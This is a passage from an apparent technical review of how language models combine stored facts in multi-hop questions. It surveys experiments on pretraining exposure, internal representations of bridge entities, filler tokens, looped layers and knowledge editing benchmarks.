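A better test is to teach the facts in pretraining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers split the people into two halves, keeping each person in the same half as their friend and enemy. Everyone had ordinary biographies, but only people in the first half also had composed sentences, which gave facts about their friend or enemy. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the first half and tested them on questions about everyone else.

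Without composed sentences, the model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly and about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine additions to the pretraining text. These are some of the results for two-hop questions:

| Added to the text about the first half | First half, people not used in fine-tuning | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences that name the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") | 0.02 | 0.02 |
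| Sentences that don't ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Accuracy for the second half stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 in all nine conditions. Even when the model could recall both single facts, it never combined them. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain the low accuracy, though the additions did sometimes make the model forget single facts about these people. A model with a design like Llama's gave similar results. So the failure doesn't depend on fine-tuning, at least in small models trained on very uniform text.

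The 0.76 is harder to interpret because the text for the first half includes the sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", which already answers the question. A model could store that as a single fact about Marcus without knowing who his friend is. This would also explain why sentences that named Delia Crane didn't help on their own, since they would teach the model to say "Ashford" after her name, which isn't in the question.

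Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations specific to each person and no general way of combining facts. One of their checks is consistent with this. If the model had derived its answers, it should have done better on questions for which it knew both single facts, but in the condition that reached 0.76, it got only 60% of those right. I would not put much weight on this check, because the model also answered 99% of single-fact questions correctly in that condition, so it should have known both facts for nearly all the questions, and the two scores should be close. Still, there is no sign here that the model derived anything.

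For the second half, the model stored both premises but couldn't derive the conclusion. For the first half, it may have stored the conclusion too, in which case its stored facts would be more like {p, q} than {p, if p then q}.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can't combine facts about people who never appeared in composed text. But Llama answered some questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who never appeared in such text. Unlike the second half of the invented people, she had a second fact that had long appeared in ordinary text.

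### Why the second fact matters

Experiments on small transformers had already found something like this. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on a made-up world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 single facts, along with many two-hop facts built from only 95% of them. The other 5% of single facts appeared only on their own.

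The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9% of new two-hop questions. After about 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered almost all new questions that combined facts from the 95%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. For questions that combined facts from the 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

They explain both results by how much the model has to store. Let N be the number of single facts available for combination, and φ the number of two-hop training facts per single fact. A model that memorises everything stores

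N + φN

facts. A model that combines facts needs one copy of each in its lower layers, for the first hop. It needs a second copy in its upper layers of those that serve as second hops, because by the time it has found the bridge, the lower layers are behind it. That is at most

2N

In one run, N was 38,000 and φ was 7.2, so memorising required storing about 312,000 facts, while combining required at most 76,000. Training applies a small penalty to large weights, so over time it favours the solution that stores fewer facts. This also fits the finding that the improvement came sooner with a higher φ, but not with more data at the same φ. However, training doesn't reward storing a second copy of a fact that never serves as a second hop, so the model never stores one.

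On this account, models struggle specifically with chains of facts. Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age, and the models succeeded even with facts that had appeared in training only on their own. A comparison needs both ages, but neither depends on the other, so the model can look them up at the same time in the same layers. Frontier models show a similar difference with natural facts. They are much better at adding two remembered numbers than at using the sum to look something up.

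That study's test used isolated facts for both hops, so it couldn't show which hop caused the failure. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the hops separately and found that, with enough training, a small model could use an isolated fact as the first hop but never as the second. They then took facts that the model had seen in two-hop questions and removed them only from the second hop. The model failed whenever a question needed one of those facts as the second hop, even if it had used the same fact as a first hop. Facts that appeared more often as second hops became usable sooner.

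In the running example, such a model would need to learn that Lennon married Yoko Ono and also see that fact at the end of another chain, perhaps in a question about the spouse of Paul McCartney's songwriting partner. It could then use the fact to answer a question about *Imagine*.

The first hop may be easier partly because of the format. In these experiments, the input lists the entity first, then the first relation, then the second. The model processes the first relation before the second, so its hidden state at that point is the same for a single fact and for a two-hop question, and training on one helps with the other. English questions like "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" use the reverse order. Even with this advantage, the first hop carried over only when 80% of the facts had appeared in two-hop questions, and not when 50% had.

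Ye and colleagues warn that large language models have much richer knowledge and probably work differently, but their result fits both experiments on Llama. Hay's birthplace had never been the second step in any chain, whereas facts about Scala very likely had been. If the result holds in large models, a new fact should be harder to use as a second step than as a first. Balesni, Korbak and Evans did not test this. A fact added by a knowledge edit might then be usable in some chains and not in others. A later section describes an editing method meant to address this problem.

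These small models can also learn premises from conclusions. Ye and colleagues left some single facts out of the training data but kept two-hop facts that relied on them, and the model could then state the missing facts. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they withheld some entities' attributes and gave only comparisons, from which the model worked out most of the attributes. So training can lead a model to store facts that its training text never states.

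### The cost of longer chains

Even when every fact appears in composed questions, longer chains take far more practice. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on facts about 500 invented people and on questions of two, three or four hops. They counted a model as successful if it answered over 80% of new questions correctly. The smallest training sets that worked were these, with the number of possible questions worked out from the 20 relations and 100 starting points:

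| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (no smaller set tested) | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the amount of training needed by about ten. Three data points are limited evidence of exponential growth, but the researchers also found a likely cause. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough, down from 2 million. So the model needed more training mainly because there were more ways to combine relations, and much less because the chains contained more facts. Teaching the model shorter chains first also cut the four-hop requirement, from 2 million questions to 100,000.

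Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers L has to grow with the number of hops k, at least for some sets of relations:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the numerical precision in bits, d is the size of a hidden state and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on the starting entity. The bound is very loose in practice. For a model the size of those in the paper (d = 768, H = 12) at 16-bit precision, it requires a second layer only once k passes a million. The paper's models did find successive entities in successive layers, which is better evidence than the bound that depth matters.

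These results make it less surprising that models rarely combine facts they have just learned. Ordinary text contains questions and statements that combine facts, but probably not for most facts, and even less often for chains of three or four facts.

### Combining facts without recalling them

Some of the difficulty remains even when the prompt contains all the facts, so that the model doesn't have to recall them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, which he had trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, linked three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

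Nearly every model scored within 5 points of that. The exceptions were the transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50% but lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models answered at least 99% of questions correctly when the prompt stated the birth year directly, so they could read the facts.

This result shows that a model can be given both premises and still not combine them. The model has to learn to follow a chain of facts separately from learning the facts themselves. The result doesn't show which facts the models stored, because they didn't have to recall any.

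Other models have clearly learned it. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some questions of this kind in the third experiment on Russ and Hay, and the large open-weight models in *ImplicitHop* answered every two-hop question when the facts were in the prompt. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu used for most of his models, and then trained it further to follow instructions, which Allen-Zhu did not do with his. He expects larger models with more data to do better, and he recommends putting simple two-hop examples into pretraining early. But even Llama, which could follow a chain of facts in its prompt, did no better than chance when it had learned the same kinds of facts from separate documents during training.

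## What happens inside the network when it combines two facts?

Language models can answer some two-hop questions without a shortcut, but fail on others even when they know both facts. To find out why, researchers have tried to locate each step inside the network. According to the usual account, a model completes "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" in three stages:

1. Early layers add information about the song to the hidden state at its title, until that state represents John Lennon.
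2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is".
3. Later layers look up Lennon's spouse at the last token, and the model produces "Yoko Ono".

This account fits two-hop questions fairly well in several models from 2023 and 2024. It fits questions with more hops less well, and even on two-hop questions a model may use other mechanisms at the same time.

### Finding the bridge

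Some of the first evidence from full-sized models was mixed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) studied three LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used the logit lens to measure how strongly the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to the singer, Stevie Wonder. The score was higher than for a prompt about someone else's song in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

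To test the second hop, the researchers strengthened the network's internal representation of Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer about the singer's mother moved closer to its answer about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases. The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second, which fits the finding that larger GPT-3 models knew more facts but were no better at combining them.

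Biran and colleagues then traced the whole process in six LLaMA and Pythia models using Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a separate prompt. That prompt lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder where the copied state goes. The model continues the pattern by naming and describing whatever the state represents. This can reveal an entity in early layers where the logit lens does not.

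For questions that the models answered correctly, these were the average layers at which the two entities first appeared in four of the models:

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, at the source entity | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Across the six models, Patchscopes found the bridge in 46% to 75% of these cases. In the rest, the method may have missed the bridge, or the model may have answered without it. The researchers had tried to prevent the second possibility by removing questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer".

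They also looked for the transfer between the two tokens. In one test, they stopped the last token from attending to the title for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They combined this with two ways of reading the last token and found signs of a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correct cases, mostly in the middle layers.

### Too late for the second fact

As we saw with Russ and Hay, a forward pass can't return to an earlier layer. If a model finishes identifying Lennon at layer ℓ₁ and can look up his spouse at layer ℓ₂, it can combine the two facts only if

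ℓ₁ < ℓ₂

At layer 10, the last token can receive only what the layers below have computed at earlier tokens, even though it comes after the title in the sentence. If the hidden state at the title doesn't represent Lennon until layer 20, no later token can get that information from it before then.

If a fact is available at several layers, the model can combine the two facts only if the earliest layer for the first comes before the latest layer for the second. A model could therefore store both facts in layers whose order prevents it from combining them.

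Biran and colleagues suspected that some failures occur because the model identifies the bridge too late. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model got the two-hop question wrong, compared with 8.9 when it got it right. The results for the other five models are less convincing. In three, the delay was about two layers or less, and in two, the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

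A more direct test is back-patching. For each failed question, the researchers saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted that state at the same token in an earlier layer. A state that already represented Lennon could then pass a second time through layers that hold facts about him. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. In all of these cases, the models could give each of the two facts when asked for it separately.

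This probably overstates how many failures come from a late bridge. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, and a failure counted as corrected if any one of them worked. Some of the successes may be luck, and nobody could have picked the right pair without knowing the answer. However, at the last token, back-patching worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as we would expect if the model needed another chance to look up the second fact.

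### Replacing the bridge

Finding Lennon in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses him to reach the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this with a similar question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin".

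The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made up of 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is active on relatively few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features affected one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that lead the model to name a capital. Together, these two groups activated features for saying "Austin".

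Because the substitute only approximates the model, the researchers checked the result by intervening in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

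The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should have kept its answer. But the analysis also found such a link, active alongside the route through Texas. The experiment doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California, and a strong enough signal could override a link that usually affects the answer.

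It also doesn't show how common two-step reasoning is. Lindsey and colleagues found the method informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published a larger test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They refined the logit lens to find, for each word, the direction in a hidden state that makes the model more likely, on average, to say that word now or later. One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens found "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

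They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the new bridge in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might already include some of the answer, "8". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the bridge with swapping the answer itself, at different depths. Swapping the bridge took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the bridge before it has computed the answer.

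The failed trials are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut or the swap may have replaced only part of its representation of the bridge. Still, the results are good evidence that recent models often derive answers to two-hop questions. Gurnee and colleagues also report that recalling a single fact doesn't depend on these representations in the same way, so recall and composition may use partly different mechanisms.

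### Copies at different depths

Small transformers that combine facts need one copy of a fact in their lower layers to use it as the first hop, and another copy in their upper layers to use it as the second. The same seems to hold for at least one pretrained language model.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied this in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* by teaching new facts to the 32-layer model OLMo-7B. Some of the new facts were like "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the test question asked what language people in his city speak, so the new fact was the first hop. Others were like "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and the question asked for the mayor of the city that contains a particular temple, so the new fact was the second hop. In both cases, the model had learned the other fact in pretraining.

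The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so that training could not change them. They measured where the right answer ranked among a fixed set of options, with 0 as the top rank. These are the averages:

| Layers frozen | New fact asked directly | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
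| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | about 9 | about 9 | 9.5 |

The model learned to state the new facts perfectly even when training could change only some of its layers. But it could barely use them as the first hop when only the last 8 layers could change, or as the second hop when only the first 24 could. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have stored each fact in both early and late layers.

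So two models can state the same fact equally well but differ in what they can derive from it. By contrast, a sentence in a belief base is available for every inference as soon as it is added.

Experiments on small transformers suggested that new facts are harder to use as the second hop of a chain than as the first. With no layers frozen, OLMo's average rank was also worse for the second hop, though the comparison is loose because the questions differed. The second-hop rank was still far better than with no fine-tuning, so a pretrained model can use a new fact as a second hop, at least to some extent. But ranking an answer first among a few options is easier than producing it unaided. It is unclear why freezing the first 24 layers improved the second-hop rank from 1.8 to 0.5. Perhaps it forced training to put more of the fact where a second hop could use it.

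Even when a model stores two facts at the right depths, something must connect the two lookups. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, training Llama to store invented marriages in earlier layers than invented birthplaces barely improved its two-hop accuracy.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to make this connection when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it already knows, because it can then use the stored fact to reduce its prediction error. If the consequence comes first in training, the model has nothing to derive it from and can only memorise it.

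The researchers tested this with invented relations called "dax" and "wug". Each city had an animal, such as a tiger for Tokyo, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". One model learned the "dax" facts before their consequences, another learned them mixed together, and a third learned the consequences first. All three learned their training sentences, but when they were then taught "dax" facts about new people, the third was much worse at deriving the consequences. The researchers found the same effect in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

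This is consistent with the failure with invented marriages and birthplaces. The new people in this experiment were all linked to cities from the earlier training, so the models had already learned which animal went with each city. Llama had to use a second fact that was also newly learned.

Other evidence suggests that models store a new fact in more than one usable form. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) reports experiments that transplanted selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original and found two routes to facts such as who co-starred with Zendaya. The model can add the information while it processes her name, or recall it at the last token before it answers. In some cases the model needed both routes, but in others either one was enough.

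### Answers that appear before the bridge

Longer chains don't fit the three-stage account so neatly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three or four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They looked at questions for which a model answered both the full question and every single hop correctly. For Llama 3 8B, these were the average layers at which the entities first appeared:

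| Hops | First bridge, at the source entity | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared well before the answer, as the usual account predicts. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared before even the first bridge, so the model can't have derived that early answer from the bridges.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and that attention in later layers selects from them. This extends the earlier account of how models recall single facts. They suggest that the model can also recall possible answers at the last token, based on the wording of the question. For example, if a question ends by asking for a continent, the model might recall "Europe" before it has identified the person or country involved. They compare this to intuition and say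 it is still a hypothesis.

They also tested whether the early information affects the final answer by disrupting hidden states and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than disrupting the source entity did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, disrupting those layers lowered it much less than disrupting the source entity did. Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, therefore seems to rely less on this early information, even though Patchscopes can detect it.

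An entity's early appearance is also weak evidence that the model has settled on an answer. Patchscopes tries several times to decode each hidden state, and a single mention of the entity can count as a success. The inversion on four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained after the researchers filtered out unreliable readings. But a plausible guess could still count as a success, and they did not exclude questions with shortcuts. They also tested only two fairly small models.

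The two accounts are partly compatible. Liu and colleagues found no inversion on two-hop questions, and they interpret the route through the bridge as the most likely of several. An early guess could raise the probability of an answer that the model later derives through the bridge. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to replace the bridge in long chains and check whether the early guess persists.

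### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give a model more hidden states but no more layers. The model could use the extra states to look up several facts in parallel, or to try the same lookup more than once.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots between a question and its answer, and used the logit lens to read the hidden states at those dots. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.

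With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 represented the first number mostly at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still represented but the sum was not, so in those cases it had recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

The dots also changed where attention went. Without them, the token that produces the answer directed up to 16% of its attention to the question. With dots, this fell to 3% or 4% at the same layer, while 13% to 18% went to the dots, which themselves attended to the question.

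To test whether the model used the information at the dots, the researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts. One asked for Mozart's age at death plus 93. They copied the cached keys and values at the dots, which later tokens can read, from the first question in each pair to the second. With 100 dots, the first question's sum rose from about 96th to 11th among the possible answers to the second, and the model gave it in 13% of pairs. The model could still read the second question, which may be why it didn't switch more often.

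In questions with two facts and 50 filler dots, the first number was readable mainly at 12 positions. Copying only those 12 had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the others had little effect.

Another comparison suggests that filler dots spread out a forward pass without making it deeper. When DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as without dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues caution that they made this comparison by eye and on a single task.

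It is less clear how filler would help with the *Imagine* question. The model may try to identify Lennon at several dots, and at one of them succeed in an early enough layer for a later layer to look up his spouse. These experiments don't test this explanation, because their tasks either combine remembered facts with arithmetic or spelling, or use no remembered facts at all. If it is right, filler should help most with chains that barely fit into the available layers, and should not help with chains that need more steps than the layers allow.

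### Running layers more than once

Looped layers would ease the limit on depth more directly. In a looped transformer, the hidden states pass through the same block of layers two or more times before the model produces a token. If the block has n layers, a fact that is available at layer ℓ₂ becomes available again n layers later. With one repeat, the condition for combining two facts becomes

ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ + n

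Suppose a model identifies Lennon at layer 20 but can look up his spouse only at layer 10. An ordinary transformer has already passed layer 10 by then. If the model runs its first 24 layers twice, it reaches layer 10 again after identifying Lennon and can look up his spouse. It could then use a single copy of each fact for either hop.

Back-patching does something similar by hand. But an ordinary model has never learned to process its later hidden states in its earlier layers, which may be one reason back-patching fails so often. A model trained with loops could learn to produce states that work as inputs on the second pass.

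GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a loop of this kind, and it handles much longer chains of facts than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its computation before each token is reportedly at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's, so added depth alone may not explain its results. Repeated access to the same facts might explain more. A loop also passes on whole hidden states, whereas a written chain of thought passes on only the words the model produced.

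This is still a hypothesis. OpenAI has reportedly attributed the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence, and outside researchers can't inspect Astra's hidden states. A better test would be to train two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, and compare how well they use facts that both can state equally well.

### Two routes to one answer

When a model answers "Austin", it may have both stored the answer and derived it. In the Dallas experiment, the same forward pass contained both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and a route through Texas. In that case, the model is like the agent with the redundant base {p, q, if p then q}, which stores q and can also derive it from the other two.

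Feng and colleagues found signs that a model can acquire both routes from the same training. They trained a model on the "dax" facts and then on their consequences. They then added the weight changes from the second stage to another copy of the model, which had learned different "dax" facts about the same people. The average rank of the consequences of those facts improved from 9.1 to 1.1. The weight changes therefore contained a way of deriving consequences that also worked on facts not used to produce them.

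But the consequences of the original facts also rose, from 8.6 to 3.3, although this copy had never learned the original facts, so the change in weights must have included some of those consequences directly. When it learned that John Doe "wug" the tiger, the model partly memorised the sentence and partly learned to work it out from his city.

Replacing the bridge and removing it therefore test different things. Replacing Texas with California promotes the answer "Sacramento", which can outweigh a shortcut to "Austin". This shows that the model can derive the answer. To test whether the model also stores it, we can remove Texas without replacing it. The shortcut would then have no competition, and the model might still output "Austin". In the terms of belief change, replacing Texas is closer to revision and removing it is closer to contraction.

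It is also possible that a shortcut and the route through Texas each make "Austin" somewhat more likely, but neither is strong enough to produce it alone. The model would then answer correctly only when both were working, so it would neither have stored the answer in full nor be able to derive it from Texas alone. The theory of belief bases doesn't allow for this.

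## If a premise is edited, do its consequences change too?

A developer might edit a model so that it places the firm from the Lyon example in Milan. If the model derives the country from the city, that one edit should be enough. If the model also stores "France" as the firm's country, the developer has to edit that separately. So the developer needs to know which consequences the model stores before choosing which propositions to edit.

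Since 2023, researchers have mostly found that when a premise is edited, its consequences don't change as they should. Only a minority of the failures look like old answers that the model had stored. More often, the edited model gives an answer that is neither the old one nor the new one, or gives no answer.

### Two early benchmarks

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept those in which GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every fact. One chain leads from the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E*. Another moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. After both edits, the model should answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s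 creator has its headquarters. The researchers worded each question in three ways and gave credit if the model answered any of them correctly.

They compared several editing methods. ROME changes the MLP weights in one layer, and MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. MEND uses a second network, which has learned to turn an ordinary training step into a targeted edit. These are the results for GPT-J:

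| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions, answered at once | Chain questions, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

An edit can't propagate through a derivation that the model could never make, so the first row limits what the others can show. Before any edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in these chains but answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly, and it probably got some of those right through shortcuts.

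The drop in the last column is more surprising. A model that writes out its reasoning only has to state the edited fact and continue from there, but accuracy still fell by half or more. The edits seem to have changed the model's reply to certain prompts without replacing the fact everywhere the model used it. On a second set of questions, about real changes such as new heads of government, GPT-J recalled every fact that ROME had edited, but it answered only 0.3% of the chain questions correctly without writing out its reasoning.

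Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested more kinds of consequence. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for instance, four of the tests ask about things that should change:

- whether the brother now has Prince as a sibling
- what Prince's siblings do for a living, where the edit is the first hop
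- who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are, where the edit is the second hop
- who the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson are, which is the same man under his full name

The other two check that Prince's existing siblings and his mother stay the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only related facts that the model knew before the edit.

Across models and sets of facts, the three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. These averages make the methods look better than they are, because the test with the alternative name was easy. On logical consequences such as the first test, ROME scored 53.8% in GPT-J for edits about randomly chosen entities, but 5.5% for edits about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on them. The gap would also be explained if models store consequences separately,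 since a model has had far more chances to memorise the consequences of a fact about someone famous.

They then sorted 200 failures by hand for each of three models edited with ROME. Depending on the model, 20% to 27% of the failures were the old answer and 31% to 45% were refusals to answer, such as "unknown". In the rest, the models gave a wrong or unrelated answer. If the main problem were that models store consequences separately, the old answer should have been much more common.

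### Old answers that survive

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked at these old answers more closely. They edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, asked three questions about each of 3,000 chains from *MQuAKE*, and set aside the cases where an edit had failed. For 15% to 24% of the chains, depending on the model and method, at least one question still got the old answer even though the model stated every edited fact correctly. For 39% to 58%, at least one got a different wrong answer.

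They attribute the old answers to shortcuts. A model may have learned to connect the next Olympic Games directly with Asia, so it still answers "Asia" after an edit moves the Games from Japan to France. As evidence, they found that the first and last entities appeared together more often in Wikipedia for chains where the model kept giving the old answer.

Some of these cases may have another explanation. The components that a model uses to recall a fact as one step of a longer question can be largely separate from those it uses to answer a direct question. An edited model might say "France" when asked for the host country and still use "Japan" inside the longer question. It would then be deriving "Asia" from an outdated premise, and the right remedy would be to edit the premise more thoroughly. Ju and colleagues did not test for this. One could do so by replacing the hidden state that represents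 the host country and checking whether the continent changes.

The researchers also tried removing the shortcuts, the stored links between a chain's first and last entities. For chains whose first and last entities appeared together more than ten times, they set to zero the MLP neurons that contributed most to the old answer. In LLaMA-2 7B edited with MEMIT, the share of chains with an old answer fell from 29% to 22%, but the share with a right answer rose only from 17% to 20%. In GPT-J, old answers fell by at most 4 points. So a model that loses its stored conclusion doesn't necessarily derive the new one. To correct this kind of stale consequence, the developer has to supply the new answer as well as remove the old one.

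### Which consequences should change?

The right answer after an edit has been clear so far, but often it isn't. Hase and colleagues used an ideal Bayesian agent to calculate the right answers for an artificial world in which a person's place of education makes certain occupations more likely. When one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates was educated, the agent's most likely occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician. In cases like this, where the agent changed its answer about a second fact, the edited language model stated the edited fact every time but gave the agent's new answer to the second question 1% of the time.

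The comparison is rather harsh on the model. In the formula, the agent estimates a person's occupation only from her education, whereas the transformer's training text also stated the occupation directly, and the model had memorised over 90% of such facts. A reader who had seen Coates described as a producer several times would have some reason to keep believing it after learning where she studied. We would expect the 1% from a model that stores the two facts separately. Whether that result is irrational depends on how much weight the direct statements deserve.

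To judge whether a model responded properly to an edit, we need to know what else it believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence for it. The apple settles the question if it is the last object in the world that you haven't examined, but it is almost no evidence if there are billions of others. Two agents with different background beliefs can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same observation. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked a model's other beliefs.

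In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a simple version of this problem in RippleEdits, which takes its answers from Wikidata. An edit might state that someone graduated from a certain university, and the test might then ask which city she lived in. A model that places the university in a different city from Wikidata will fail, even if it reasons perfectly from the facts it stores. Dong and colleagues removed the questions that depended on facts the model didn't share with Wikidata. For Llama 3 8B, edited with a variant of MEMIT, accuracy on logical consequences rose only from 19.3% to 19.5%, so this flaw in the test did not explain why the model failed.

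Some edits also leave their consequences open. If a model has stored different fathers for Alice and Carol and then learns that they are sisters, it should change one of the fathers. But Carol's family might have adopted Alice, or Alice's family might have adopted Carol. Dong and colleagues include both options in their rule and let the user choose. In the theory of belief change, this is the case where several sets of beliefs could survive and logic doesn't determine which one should.

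### Writing the consequences out

The most direct remedy is to work out the consequences before the edit and edit them too. *ChainEdit* first searches Wikidata for regular connections between relations, such as the rule that a person's mother is usually her father's spouse. It then uses a language model to judge which of these rules hold in general. Given an edit, such as the paper's example that Alice's father is Carol, the system finds the matching rules and asks the model for the missing fact, here the name of Carol's spouse. If the model answers "Mary", the system makes two edits together, one that Alice's father is Carol and one that her mother is Mary.

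This raised accuracy on logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7% when used with MEMIT in Llama 3 8B. Recall of the original edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. The variant built to fix this problem brought recall back up to 98.2%.

The improvement was mostly limited to logical consequences. Across four editing methods in the same model, accuracy on these rose by 40 to 46 points, while accuracy on two-hop questions rose by 3 to 14. The rules covered the kinds of relation that the logical-consequence test asks about, so that test largely measures whether the extra edits worked. The model became only slightly better at drawing conclusions. In another version of the test, Dong and colleagues put the missing fact in the prompt, so the model only had to combine it with the edited fact. Without the extra edits, it still got only 33% of the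 logical consequences right.

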